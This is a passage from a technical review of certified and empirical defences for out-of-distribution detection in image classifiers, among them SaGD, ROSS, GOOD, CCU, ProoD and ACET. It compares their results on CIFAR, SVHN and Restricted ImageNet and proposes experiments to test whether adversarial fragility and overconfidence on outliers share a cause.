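ATOM and ATD both need a collection of outliers. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) introduces SaGD, which trains only on real images. It places each image in two feature spaces, one spherical and one hyperbolic, and brings images of the same class together. Hyperbolic space suits classes that form a hierarchy. An image's score depends on its distance, in the resulting features, from one of its nearest training images.

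SaGD perturbs the training images with Jitter, an attack that rescales the logits and adds random noise to its objective. SaGD also uses sharpness-aware minimisation, which updates the weights according to the loss at nearby weights where it is especially high. This favours solutions where small changes to the weights have little effect on the loss.

Li and colleagues compared SaGD with mainstream detectors under five attacks of radius 8/255 on both real images and outliers. The last column gives the share of outliers that pass the detector, averaged over the five attacks and a test with no attack. All figures are percentages for CIFAR-10.

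| Detector | AUC, no attack | AUC under PGD | Outliers that pass, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, ordinary training | 91.6 | 48.0 | 82.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance, ordinary training | 96.8 | 73.6 | 64.9 |
| ATOM | 88.2 | 72.6 | 56.1 |
| ATD | 94.2 | 79.6 | 42.6 |
| SaGD | 95.8 | 94.7 | 27.7 |

Entropy measures how evenly the softmax spreads its probability, and Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from each class. Jitter accounts for most of SaGD's advantage. On average, 73.4% of outliers passed without adversarial training, and 78.7% passed when PGD replaced Jitter. When only the sharpness-aware step was omitted, 32.4% passed, more than with the full method. On CIFAR-100, about half of the outliers passed even with the full method.

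These attacks were probably much weaker than those of Azizmalayeri and colleagues. ATOM's AUC under PGD was 72.6% here but 6.7% under their double attack at the same radius, although the two ATOM networks also differed. On CIFAR-100, SaGD's AUC rose from 87.3% without an attack to 88.1% under PGD. An attacker who targets the detection score can always leave an image unchanged, so an effective attack should not improve detection. The five attacks were designed to change a classifier's label and may have been used that way here. Li and colleagues show that SaGD withstands these perturbations, but an attack that targets its distance score could find many more failures.

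### Scores from noisy copies

Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, avoid retraining altogether. Their method, ROSS, makes 25 copies of an image with different Gaussian noise and computes an existing detector's score for each. It takes the median score $m$ and the median absolute deviation $v$, which measures how much the scores vary. The final score is

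$$\min(t, m) + \max(0, m - t)\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{v}\right)$$

The threshold $t$ is set so that 95% of real validation images score above it, and λ is 0.05. Suppose $t$ is 0.6 and an image has a median score of 0.8. If its scores vary by 0.05, the final score is 0.6 + 0.2 × 2, or 1.0. If they vary by only 0.01, it is 1.8. An image with a median of 0.5 keeps that score no matter how little its scores vary, because some outliers have low but very stable scores.

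ROSS was designed partly to address a weakness in detectors that perturb images themselves. Before scoring an image, ODIN perturbs it to raise its score, while PRO perturbs it to lower its score. Stoica and colleagues argue that ODIN therefore protects mainly against attacks that raise the scores of outliers, and PRO mainly against attacks that lower the scores of real images. They tested this with 40 steps of PGD at radius 4/255, attacking outliers and real images separately. In the table, PRO and ROSS both build on fDBD, which estimates an image's distance from the boundary between classes. The figures are AUCs in per cent.

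| Detector | CIFAR-10, attack on real images | CIFAR-10, attack on outliers | CIFAR-100, attack on real images | CIFAR-100, attack on outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fDBD | 58.9 | 43.5 | 32.9 | 30.4 |
| PRO | 72.4 | 47.6 | 38.8 | 28.4 |
| ODIN | 50.4 | 25.9 | 27.8 | 31.4 |
| ROSS | 74.3 | 74.6 | 57.1 | 58.5 |

PRO fits the argument, since it helps mostly against attacks on real images and slightly worsens the result for outliers on CIFAR-100. ODIN fits less well, because it should be better against attacks on outliers but was much worse on CIFAR-10. ROSS is the only detector in the table that performs about equally against both kinds of attack.

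At the radius of 8/255 that Azizmalayeri and colleagues used, ROSS loses most of its advantage over random guessing. On CIFAR-10, its AUC fell to about 59% whether the attack perturbed ordinary images or outliers, and more than 80% of outliers passed as ordinary images. On CIFAR-100, its AUC fell below 50%. More noise makes the detector more robust but makes ordinary images and outliers harder to tell apart. With another base score, GEN, raising the noise level from 0.025 to 0.1 increased the AUC under the strongest attack on outliers from 18.9% to 54.3%, but lowered the AUC without an attack from 91.2% to 84.7%.

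The premise that outliers have less stable scores also failed on CIFAR-100. With GEN, stability alone had an AUC of 34.4%, so the real images usually had less stable scores than the outliers. The median alone did as well as the full method, which suggests that most of the method's performance on that dataset came from smoothing.

The main attacks targeted the base score, not the final ROSS score. Stoica and colleagues also tried attacking ROSS itself, using five noisy copies, and found this attack weaker. Five copies give only a rough estimate of how to change the image, so an attack that uses more computation might succeed more often. ROSS also leaves the classifier unchanged, and an attacker who changes the label it gives a frog image may not need to lower the image's familiarity score.

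### Interval bounds on confidence

A failed attack does not prove that a detector is safe. This is a particular problem near outliers, where all the units in a layer may output zero, so the gradient is also zero and PGD has no direction to follow. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, by Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, therefore introduces GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), which calculates an upper bound on the confidence that any perturbation within the radius can produce.

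GOOD replaces each pixel value with an interval and passes the intervals through the network. If a layer's inputs lie between $\underline{x}$ and $\overline{x}$, its outputs lie between

$$\underline{h} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{+}\underline{x} + W^{-}\overline{x} + b\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \overline{h} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{+}\overline{x} + W^{-}\underline{x} + b\big)$$

where $W^{+}$ contains the positive weights and $W^{-}$ the negative ones. The largest output combines the upper ends of inputs with positive weights and the lower ends of inputs with negative weights.

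Take an image with two pixel values, 0.5 and 0.2, and a radius of 0.1. The intervals are [0.4, 0.6] and [0.1, 0.3]. Let the layer have two units:

- The first computes $2x_1 - x_2$. Its smallest value is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5, and its largest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1.
- The second computes $x_1 + x_2$. Its smallest value is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, and its largest is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9.

All these values are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged. If the first unit is the frog logit and the second is the ship logit, the frog logit can be higher by at most 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6, and the ship logit by at most 0.4. The confidence therefore cannot exceed $1/(1 + e^{-0.6})$, or 64.6%, anywhere within the radius.

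This limit is valid but too high. It would require $x_1$ to be 0.6 in the first unit and 0.4 in the second at the same time. The true lead of frog is $x_1 - 2x_2$, which is at most 0.4, so the confidence is at most 59.9%. In a deep network, this overestimate can grow from layer to layer. For an ordinary network the limit is practically 100%, so GOOD has to train the network to have useful limits.

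For each outlier, GOOD computes the largest possible lead $u$ of any class over any other and adds the loss $\log(1 + u^2/2)$ to the cross-entropy on real images. The logarithm dampens the effect of $u$, which can be enormous early in training. The loss approaches zero only when all logits are nearly equal throughout the ball.

### Training on a chosen share of outliers

Applying this loss to every outlier works badly on CIFAR-10, because Tiny Images still contains pictures of CIFAR-10 classes. GOOD therefore sorts the outliers in each batch by their loss and applies the interval bound only to a chosen share with the lowest losses. With a share of 80%, GOOD applies the bound to 102 of 128 outliers and trains for low confidence on only the unperturbed image for the other 26.

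The table shows CIFAR-10 results in per cent at an L-infinity radius of 0.01, about a third of 8/255. The number after GOOD is the share of outliers. The adversarial AUC comes from an attack on the outliers, and the guaranteed AUC comes from the calculated limits.

| Training | Accuracy | CIFAR-100, AUC | CIFAR-100, adversarial AUC | CIFAR-100, guaranteed AUC | Uniform noise, guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
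| Ordinary | 90.1 | 84.3 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ACET | 89.3 | 90.7 | 74.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GOOD, 40 | 89.5 | 89.6 | 38.2 | 24.8 | 89.8 |
| GOOD, 80 | 90.1 | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 | 95.3 |
| GOOD, 100 | 90.1 | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 | 99.0 |

A larger share improved the guarantee but worsened detection of unperturbed CIFAR-100 images. At 100%, the network's average confidence on real photographs was 49.6%, compared with 95.1% after ordinary training, although its accuracy was the same. The guarantee for uniform noise is strong at every share shown. For CIFAR-100 images, the guarantee is at best close to chance, but at a share of 80% it is still higher than the 11.0% that outlier exposure achieved under attack. ACET performed better than GOOD against the attack on CIFAR-100 images but provides no guarantee.

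GOOD did much better on house numbers, which look less like the outliers. With a share of 100%, its SVHN network classified 96.3% of test images correctly and, at radius 0.03, had a guaranteed AUC of at least 97.3% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and classrooms. The MNIST network separated unperturbed letters from digits with an AUC of 99.0%, but its guaranteed AUC for letters was only 3.3% at the much larger radius of 0.3.

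All these guarantees concern outliers. GOOD trains on unperturbed real images, so an attacker may still change a real image's predicted class or lower the confidence until the detector rejects the image. The comparison includes only accuracy on clean images. Certifying the labels of real images had reduced clean accuracy far more. An earlier network trained with interval bounds for that purpose reached only 71.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255.

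### Guarantees from density and from a second network

Meinke and Hein had earlier obtained a guarantee without passing intervals through the classifier. Their method, CCU (certified certain uncertainty), fits one density to the training images, $p(x \mid i)$, and another to the outliers, $p(x \mid o)$. Both are mixtures of Gaussians. The densities determine how much weight the classifier's answer gets:

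$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x, i)\, p(x \mid i) + \frac{1}{K}\, p(x \mid o)}{p(x \mid i) + p(x \mid o)}$$

Far from the training images, the first density becomes negligible compared with the second, and every class gets nearly 1/K. This removes the high confidence that the ReLU theorem predicts for distant inputs. It also limits confidence within a whole region. If the density ratio $p(x \mid i)/p(x \mid o)$ never exceeds $b$ there, the confidence is at most

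$$\frac{1}{K} \cdot \frac{1 + Kb}{1 + b} .$$

With ten classes and $b = 0.01$, the limit is 10.9%, even if the classifier alone would be certain of a frog.

CCU measures distance according to how the training images vary, so its guaranteed regions have a different shape from an L-infinity ball. When Bitterwolf and colleagues converted the guarantee to L-infinity, the guaranteed AUC was zero even for uniform noise. For the model trained on CIFAR-10, the AUC under attack was 100% for noise but only 23.3% for CIFAR-100 images and 14.8% for house numbers, because a simple density cannot reliably separate one kind of photograph from another.

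ProoD, the later method of Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein that keeps confidence low on distant inputs, replaces the densities with its second network's estimate, $q(x)$, of the probability that an image is in-distribution. The combined output is

$$p(y \mid x) = q(x)\, p(y \mid x, i) + \frac{1 - q(x)}{K}$$

Only the second network needs interval bounds. If they show that $q$ stays below 20% around an outlier, the confidence of a ten-class classifier cannot exceed 0.2 + 0.8/10, or 28%. The classifier needs no interval training, so it can keep its usual accuracy.

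Neither CCU nor ProoD guarantees anything about the class predicted for a perturbed real image. Both adjust confidence without changing which class ranks first, so an attack that makes the original classifier rank "ship" above "frog" does the same to the combined output. Adversarial training could make the classifier more robust, but the certificate would still cover only the confidence on outliers. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also believe certified methods cannot compete with adversarial training at a radius of 8/255, although they give no figures for that comparison.

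## Whether the two failures come apart

Researchers have traditionally studied adversarial perturbations and outliers as separate problems, according to the survey *Out-of-Distribution Data* (2024), but this is not evidence that the two failures have separate causes. Two methods that each fixed only one of the failures would be better evidence. One would keep a network's labels stable on perturbed photographs but leave it confident about outliers, and the other would lower its confidence on outliers but leave its labels easy to change. A single method that helps with one failure more than the other is not enough, because the other may be harder to fix.

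### Opposite effects on the same dataset

Adversarial training, which perturbs only real images, and ACET, which perturbs only outliers, come close to this pattern. Augustin and colleagues used both methods on Restricted ImageNet and SVHN, with one architecture per dataset. They attacked real images within an L2 radius of 3.5 on Restricted ImageNet and 0.5 on SVHN, and outliers within twice that radius. The table gives robust accuracy on real images and average worst-case AUC on outliers, both in per cent.

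| Training | Restricted ImageNet, robust accuracy | Restricted ImageNet, worst-case AUC | SVHN, robust accuracy | SVHN, worst-case AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 8.5 |
| AT, larger radius | 47.7 | 37.5 | 68.1 | 51.1 |
| ACET | 6.2 | 87.5 | 28.8 | 96.0 |

On Restricted ImageNet, the adversarially trained network classified nearly half of the attacked photographs correctly, compared with one in sixteen for the ACET network. ACET did better on attacked outliers, with a worst-case AUC between 83% and 100% on every outlier set. The adversarially trained network's was between 33% and 50%, no better than guessing.

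The SVHN results show the same reversal, but it is smaller because ACET also improved robust accuracy considerably. Most of that improvement disappeared under a stronger attack. At an L2 radius of 1.0, Augustin and colleagues measured robust accuracies of 4.2% for ACET and 26.4% for adversarial training.

The two failures separate even more clearly on outliers that no attacker has changed. On Restricted ImageNet, outlier exposure cut average confidence on outliers from 67.9% to 20.6%, but its robust accuracy was zero. Adversarial training reached 47.7% robust accuracy but raised average confidence on outliers to 75.2%. A network can therefore have low confidence on ordinary outliers without any resistance to small perturbations of real images.

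In the toy experiment in *HALO*, adversarial training on labelled points alone also fell short on perturbed outliers, while training on perturbed versions of both labelled points and outliers handled every allowed perturbation correctly. Croce and colleagues found that L2-robust networks on the RobustBench leaderboard generally detected outliers about as well as ordinary networks did. Their large gain in robust accuracy evidently brought no comparable gain in outlier detection.

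### Training on noise alone

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network to make no errors on Gaussian noise, but one gradient step from a noise image could still fool it. The noise training did not significantly reduce the error on clean test digits, whereas adversarial training did, from 0.94% to 0.84% in one comparison. Goodfellow and colleagues do not report how the noise-trained network handled perturbed digits, so the experiment does not directly compare the two failures.

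The original ACET experiments allow such a comparison. Hein and colleagues trained ACET models only on labelled images and smoothed noise, then tested whether confidence separated clean test images from perturbed ones. The L-infinity radius for test images was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on the other datasets, and for noise it was 0.3 throughout. All figures are AUCs in per cent.

| Training data | Perturbed test images, ordinary | Perturbed test images, CEDA | Perturbed test images, ACET | Perturbed noise, ACET |
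|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35.8 | 54.9 | 69.2 | 99.2 |
| SVHN | 0.4 | 0.9 | 77.8 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 51.2 | 99.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 26.7 | 99.8 |

On CIFAR-10, ACET's confidence separated perturbed noise from real photographs almost perfectly, but it was practically useless for recognising perturbed photographs, with a score of 51.2%. This supports treating the two failures as separate. However, the ordinary network scored only 3.4%, and its average confidence on perturbed photographs was 100%, compared with 63.3% for ACET. Training on noise had therefore changed the network's response near photographs, even though the noise looked nothing like them.

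Hein and colleagues had hoped for such an effect because adversarial examples typically lie off the set of natural images, which would make them a kind of outlier. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* instead treats a slightly perturbed photograph as in-distribution. In its tests, both standard and robust detectors rejected few photographs perturbed within an L-infinity radius of 1/255. The two results need not conflict, since the radius of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 is about 25 times larger.

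Such detection results also depend on the attacker's goal. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* tests a score based on how stable a network's decision is under small changes. At a radius of 4/255, this score separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUC of 80% when the attacker ignored the score. The AUC fell to 9% when the attacker also tried to make the decision stable. An attack designed to keep confidence high might also lower the ACET figures for perturbed test images.

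### Effects that carry over

The best evidence for a link comes from ACET with natural outliers. On CIFAR-10, it raised robust accuracy from zero to 52.3% without training on perturbed real images. It also protected against more than one kind of attack. At an L-infinity radius of 8/255, the ACET network classified 12.7% of images correctly, compared with 14.3% for a network adversarially trained at an L2 radius of 0.25. When Augustin and colleagues used the ACET network to perturb real photographs towards another class, recognisable class features appeared, much as they do with adversarially trained networks.

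Adversarial training also helps on inputs it did not perturb in training, raising the worst-case AUC on CIFAR-10 from 1.6% to 57.4%. These effects vary in size by dataset. For the inputs each method did not perturb in training, the next table compares its improvement over ordinary training with the other method's improvement.

| Dataset | ACET's gain in robust accuracy, as a share of AT's | AT's gain in worst-case AUC, as a share of ACET's |
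|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 74% | 69% |
| SVHN | 42% | 49% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 13% | 43% |

The two failures are thus much more closely linked on CIFAR-10 than on Restricted ImageNet. Similarity between outliers and training images does not explain this difference, because both datasets used outliers from the same source as their training images. The CIFAR-10 outliers came from the same larger collection, and the Restricted ImageNet outliers came from the remaining ImageNet classes. RATIO provides more evidence of a link, because it had a higher worst-case AUC than ACET on all three datasets and a higher robust accuracy than adversarial training at the same radius. CCAT does too, because it trains for low confidence only near real images but also had low confidence on perturbed noise.

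Augustin and colleagues' explanation for RATIO, that photographs and outliers share misleading features, may apply here too. Suppose a network adds 2 to the frog logit whenever an image has a faint speckled texture. An attacker can add this texture to a photograph of a ship to move it towards "frog". If some outliers have the same texture, training the network to give a uniform output on them pushes the texture's weight towards zero, which also weakens the attack on the ship.

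*Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) uses this idea to improve accuracy on real images, both clean and attacked. Its method, OAT, adds outliers with uniform labels to the training set, with or without perturbation. According to the paper's theoretical analysis, adversarial training on such outliers also affects the weights of robust features, the ones a classifier should rely on. Accurate classification therefore still requires labelled images.

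An earlier experiment found some protection even without perturbing the outliers. *Out-Distribution Training Confers Robustness to Deep Neural Networks* (Abbasi and Gagné, 2018) added a "dustbin" class for unrelated images. For CIFAR-10, they filled this class with 30,000 CIFAR-100 images, after removing class groups that resembled CIFAR-10's. They tested the network on adversarial examples made with one gradient-sign step against a different network.

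The CIFAR-10 classifier misclassified 24.5% of these examples, down from 47.6%, and put 30.5% in the dustbin. It classified 45.0% correctly, down from 52.4%, so it probably rejected some images that the ordinary network would have got right. On MNIST, with printed letters as outliers, the network rejected 65.2% of the examples. Direct attacks with two gradient steps also succeeded less often on CIFAR-10, 49.3% of the time instead of 89.2%.

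However, these attacks were weak, and Abbasi and Gagné acknowledge that more steps can raise the success rate. Outlier exposure, which also trains on unperturbed outliers, had zero robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the much stronger attacks of Augustin and colleagues. Outlier exposure has no dustbin class, so the comparison is not exact, but this result suggests that much of the 2018 effect would disappear under a stronger attack.

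### Noisy photographs and pure noise

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) connects adversarial examples to a classifier's errors on real photographs with added Gaussian noise. These images differ from pure static because they still have a correct label, the class of the original photograph.

For a linear classifier, the error rate on noisy copies of an image determines the distance to the nearest error exactly. If the noise has standard deviation σ per pixel value and the classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies, the L2 distance from the clean image to the nearest error is

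$$d = -\sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance is 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 from the original, so a rare error in random noise implies an adversarial example more than 20 times closer.

Neural networks are not linear, but Ford and colleagues found that most test images in their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet experiments came close to this prediction. Adversarial training and training on noisy photographs each improved both robustness to noise and the distance to the nearest error. On MNIST, however, an adversarially trained network resisted small perturbations but handled noise no better. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that adding random noise to MNIST digits during training gave almost no protection against gradient-sign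 examples. The error rate on these examples was 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, compared with 89.4% without noise.

The link between adversarial examples and noisy photographs does not necessarily extend to pure noise. A network passes the pure-noise test if it gives every class a probability of 10%, whether or not it can recognise a frog in a noisy photograph. The two tasks also differ greatly in difficulty. Goodfellow and colleagues could reduce the error on pure noise to zero, whereas a CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained on noisy photographs classified only 77.5% of noisy test photographs correctly at σ = 0.15.

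A second result from Ford and colleagues does apply to static, because it holds for any region of the input space. If a fraction $\mu < 1/2$ of Gaussian noise samples with standard deviation $\sigma$ falls inside a region, then at least half of all samples lie within an L2 distance of $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of that region. The region can be the set of inputs on which a classifier is more than 95% confident. For Gaussian static around mid-grey with $\sigma = 0.29$, about the standard deviation of uniform noise, if the classifier is that confident on 1% of the samples, then at least half of them are within 0.67 of a confident input, although that input may have pixel values outside the valid range.

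This may explain why one gradient step could still fool the noise-trained network of Goodfellow and colleagues. Their Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 1. If the network's error rate on this noise were one in a million, a test of 10,000 samples would probably find no errors, but at least half of the samples would still be within 4.8 of an error. That is a fairly short distance, since a typical sample of this noise for MNIST is about 28 from the centre of the distribution. The result links errors on random noise to errors on perturbed noise, but links neither to attacks on clean photographs.

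### Why opposite effects do not rule out a shared cause

The reversal on Restricted ImageNet shows that the two failures can respond to different treatments, but they may still have the same cause. Abbasi and Gagné attribute both to over-generalisation, in which a classifier makes decisions across the whole input space, including regions without training data. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute both to excessive linearity.

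Over-generalisation could easily produce the reversal. Adversarial training controls the output in small balls around real images, and ACET controls it in balls around outliers. If a network's outputs are unreliable wherever training does not control them, each method will fix them in the region it covers and leave much of the other region unchanged. Two separate causes would produce the same pattern, so we can't use the reversal to decide whether the failures have one cause or two.

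The reversal rules out the idea that both failures reflect a single property and that any successful treatment must therefore improve both by a similar amount. So a developer cannot rely on a network's robust accuracy instead of testing its confidence on outliers, even if over-generalisation is the root cause of both problems.

The effects that carry over are hard to reconcile with the strictest version of the coverage argument, in which training has no influence outside the regions it covers. But they also have more than one possible explanation. A method could weaken the misleading features that both failures share, or it could make the network's output change more slowly everywhere, which might reduce both problems even if they are otherwise unrelated.

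### Differences between the compared networks

Several differences between the networks could exaggerate or hide a separation between the two failures. One is architecture, which matters mainly on CIFAR-10, where the ACET network was smaller. It cannot explain the reversal on Restricted ImageNet or SVHN.

The radii were less evenly matched. On Restricted ImageNet, the attacks used radius 3.5 around real images and radius 7 around outliers. ACET trained at radius 7 around outliers, and adversarial training used radius 3.5 around real images. ACET's robust accuracy of 6.2% is strong evidence that the two failures can occur separately, because its test was relatively easy, with an attack radius half its training radius. The worst-case AUC of 37.5% for adversarial training is weaker evidence, because its test was relatively hard, with an attack radius twice its training radius. Raising that training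 radius from 1.75 to 3.5 had increased the AUC from 16.3% to 37.5%, and a larger one might increase it further.

Another difference is that ACET trained on outliers and adversarial training did not. Outlier exposure is a partial control for this, because it used outliers without perturbing them. Its worst-case AUC on Restricted ImageNet was only 1.8%, so ACET's success under attack must come largely from the perturbations.

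Augustin and colleagues did not include the corresponding control for adversarial training, which would combine perturbed real images with unperturbed outliers. This combination, called AOE, did almost as well as ALOE when Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked outliers on CIFAR-10. Adding unperturbed outliers to adversarial training could therefore remove part of the apparent separation between the two failures, at least in some settings.

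The attack on outliers was also less thorough than AutoAttack, which was used to measure robust accuracy. AutoAttack includes a method that does not need gradients, while the outlier attack relied entirely on them. Gradients may vanish where ACET has made the output nearly flat, so ACET's worst-case AUC of 87.5% may be too high. It would still have to fall by 50 points to match that of adversarial training.

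Temperature, the constant that divides the logits, is a smaller concern because it mainly affects average confidence. Augustin and colleagues divided the ACET network's logits on Restricted ImageNet by 0.34, which almost tripled the gaps between them, but average confidence on outliers was still only 34.9%. The reversal is also too large to be likely due to chance, but smaller differences are less certain because each method has only one network per dataset and radius.

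### An experiment to separate the explanations

A better experiment would keep the architecture fixed, as Krumpl and colleagues did for their 56 ImageNet networks, and train several networks for each method. It would use the same radius around real images and outliers, in both training and testing. The main comparison would cross two choices:

- Training uses real images either unperturbed or perturbed.
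- Training uses no outliers, unperturbed outliers or perturbed outliers, with a uniform target for every outlier.

These choices give six kinds of network, including the missing combination of adversarial training with plain outliers. For each one, researchers would measure robust accuracy on real images. They would also measure confidence and AUC on unrelated photographs and static, before and after an attack. They would need gradient-free attacks on both real images and outliers.

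This comparison would show how far each treatment carries over, but not why. To find out, researchers could repeat the training with pixel-shuffled copies of the same outliers. Shuffling keeps every pixel value, so each copy is as far from mid-grey as the original, but it destroys the natural textures and shapes. If shared misleading features explain the carry-over, natural outliers should raise robust accuracy much more than their shuffled copies do. If general smoothing explains it, both sets should help about equally, and the logits should change more slowly around static and unrelated photographs that training did not cover.

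The coverage explanation needs another test, with outliers at different distances from the training images. Researchers could blend an increasing proportion of a real image into each outlier, stopping well before the real object becomes recognisable. If the coverage explanation is right, robust accuracy should rise steadily as the blends get closer to real images, even when the outliers are shuffled noise. If the two failures have separate causes, moving the outliers closer should improve robust accuracy only slightly. The experiment should use both CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, because ACET achieved 74% of adversarial training's gain in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 13% on Restricted ImageNet.
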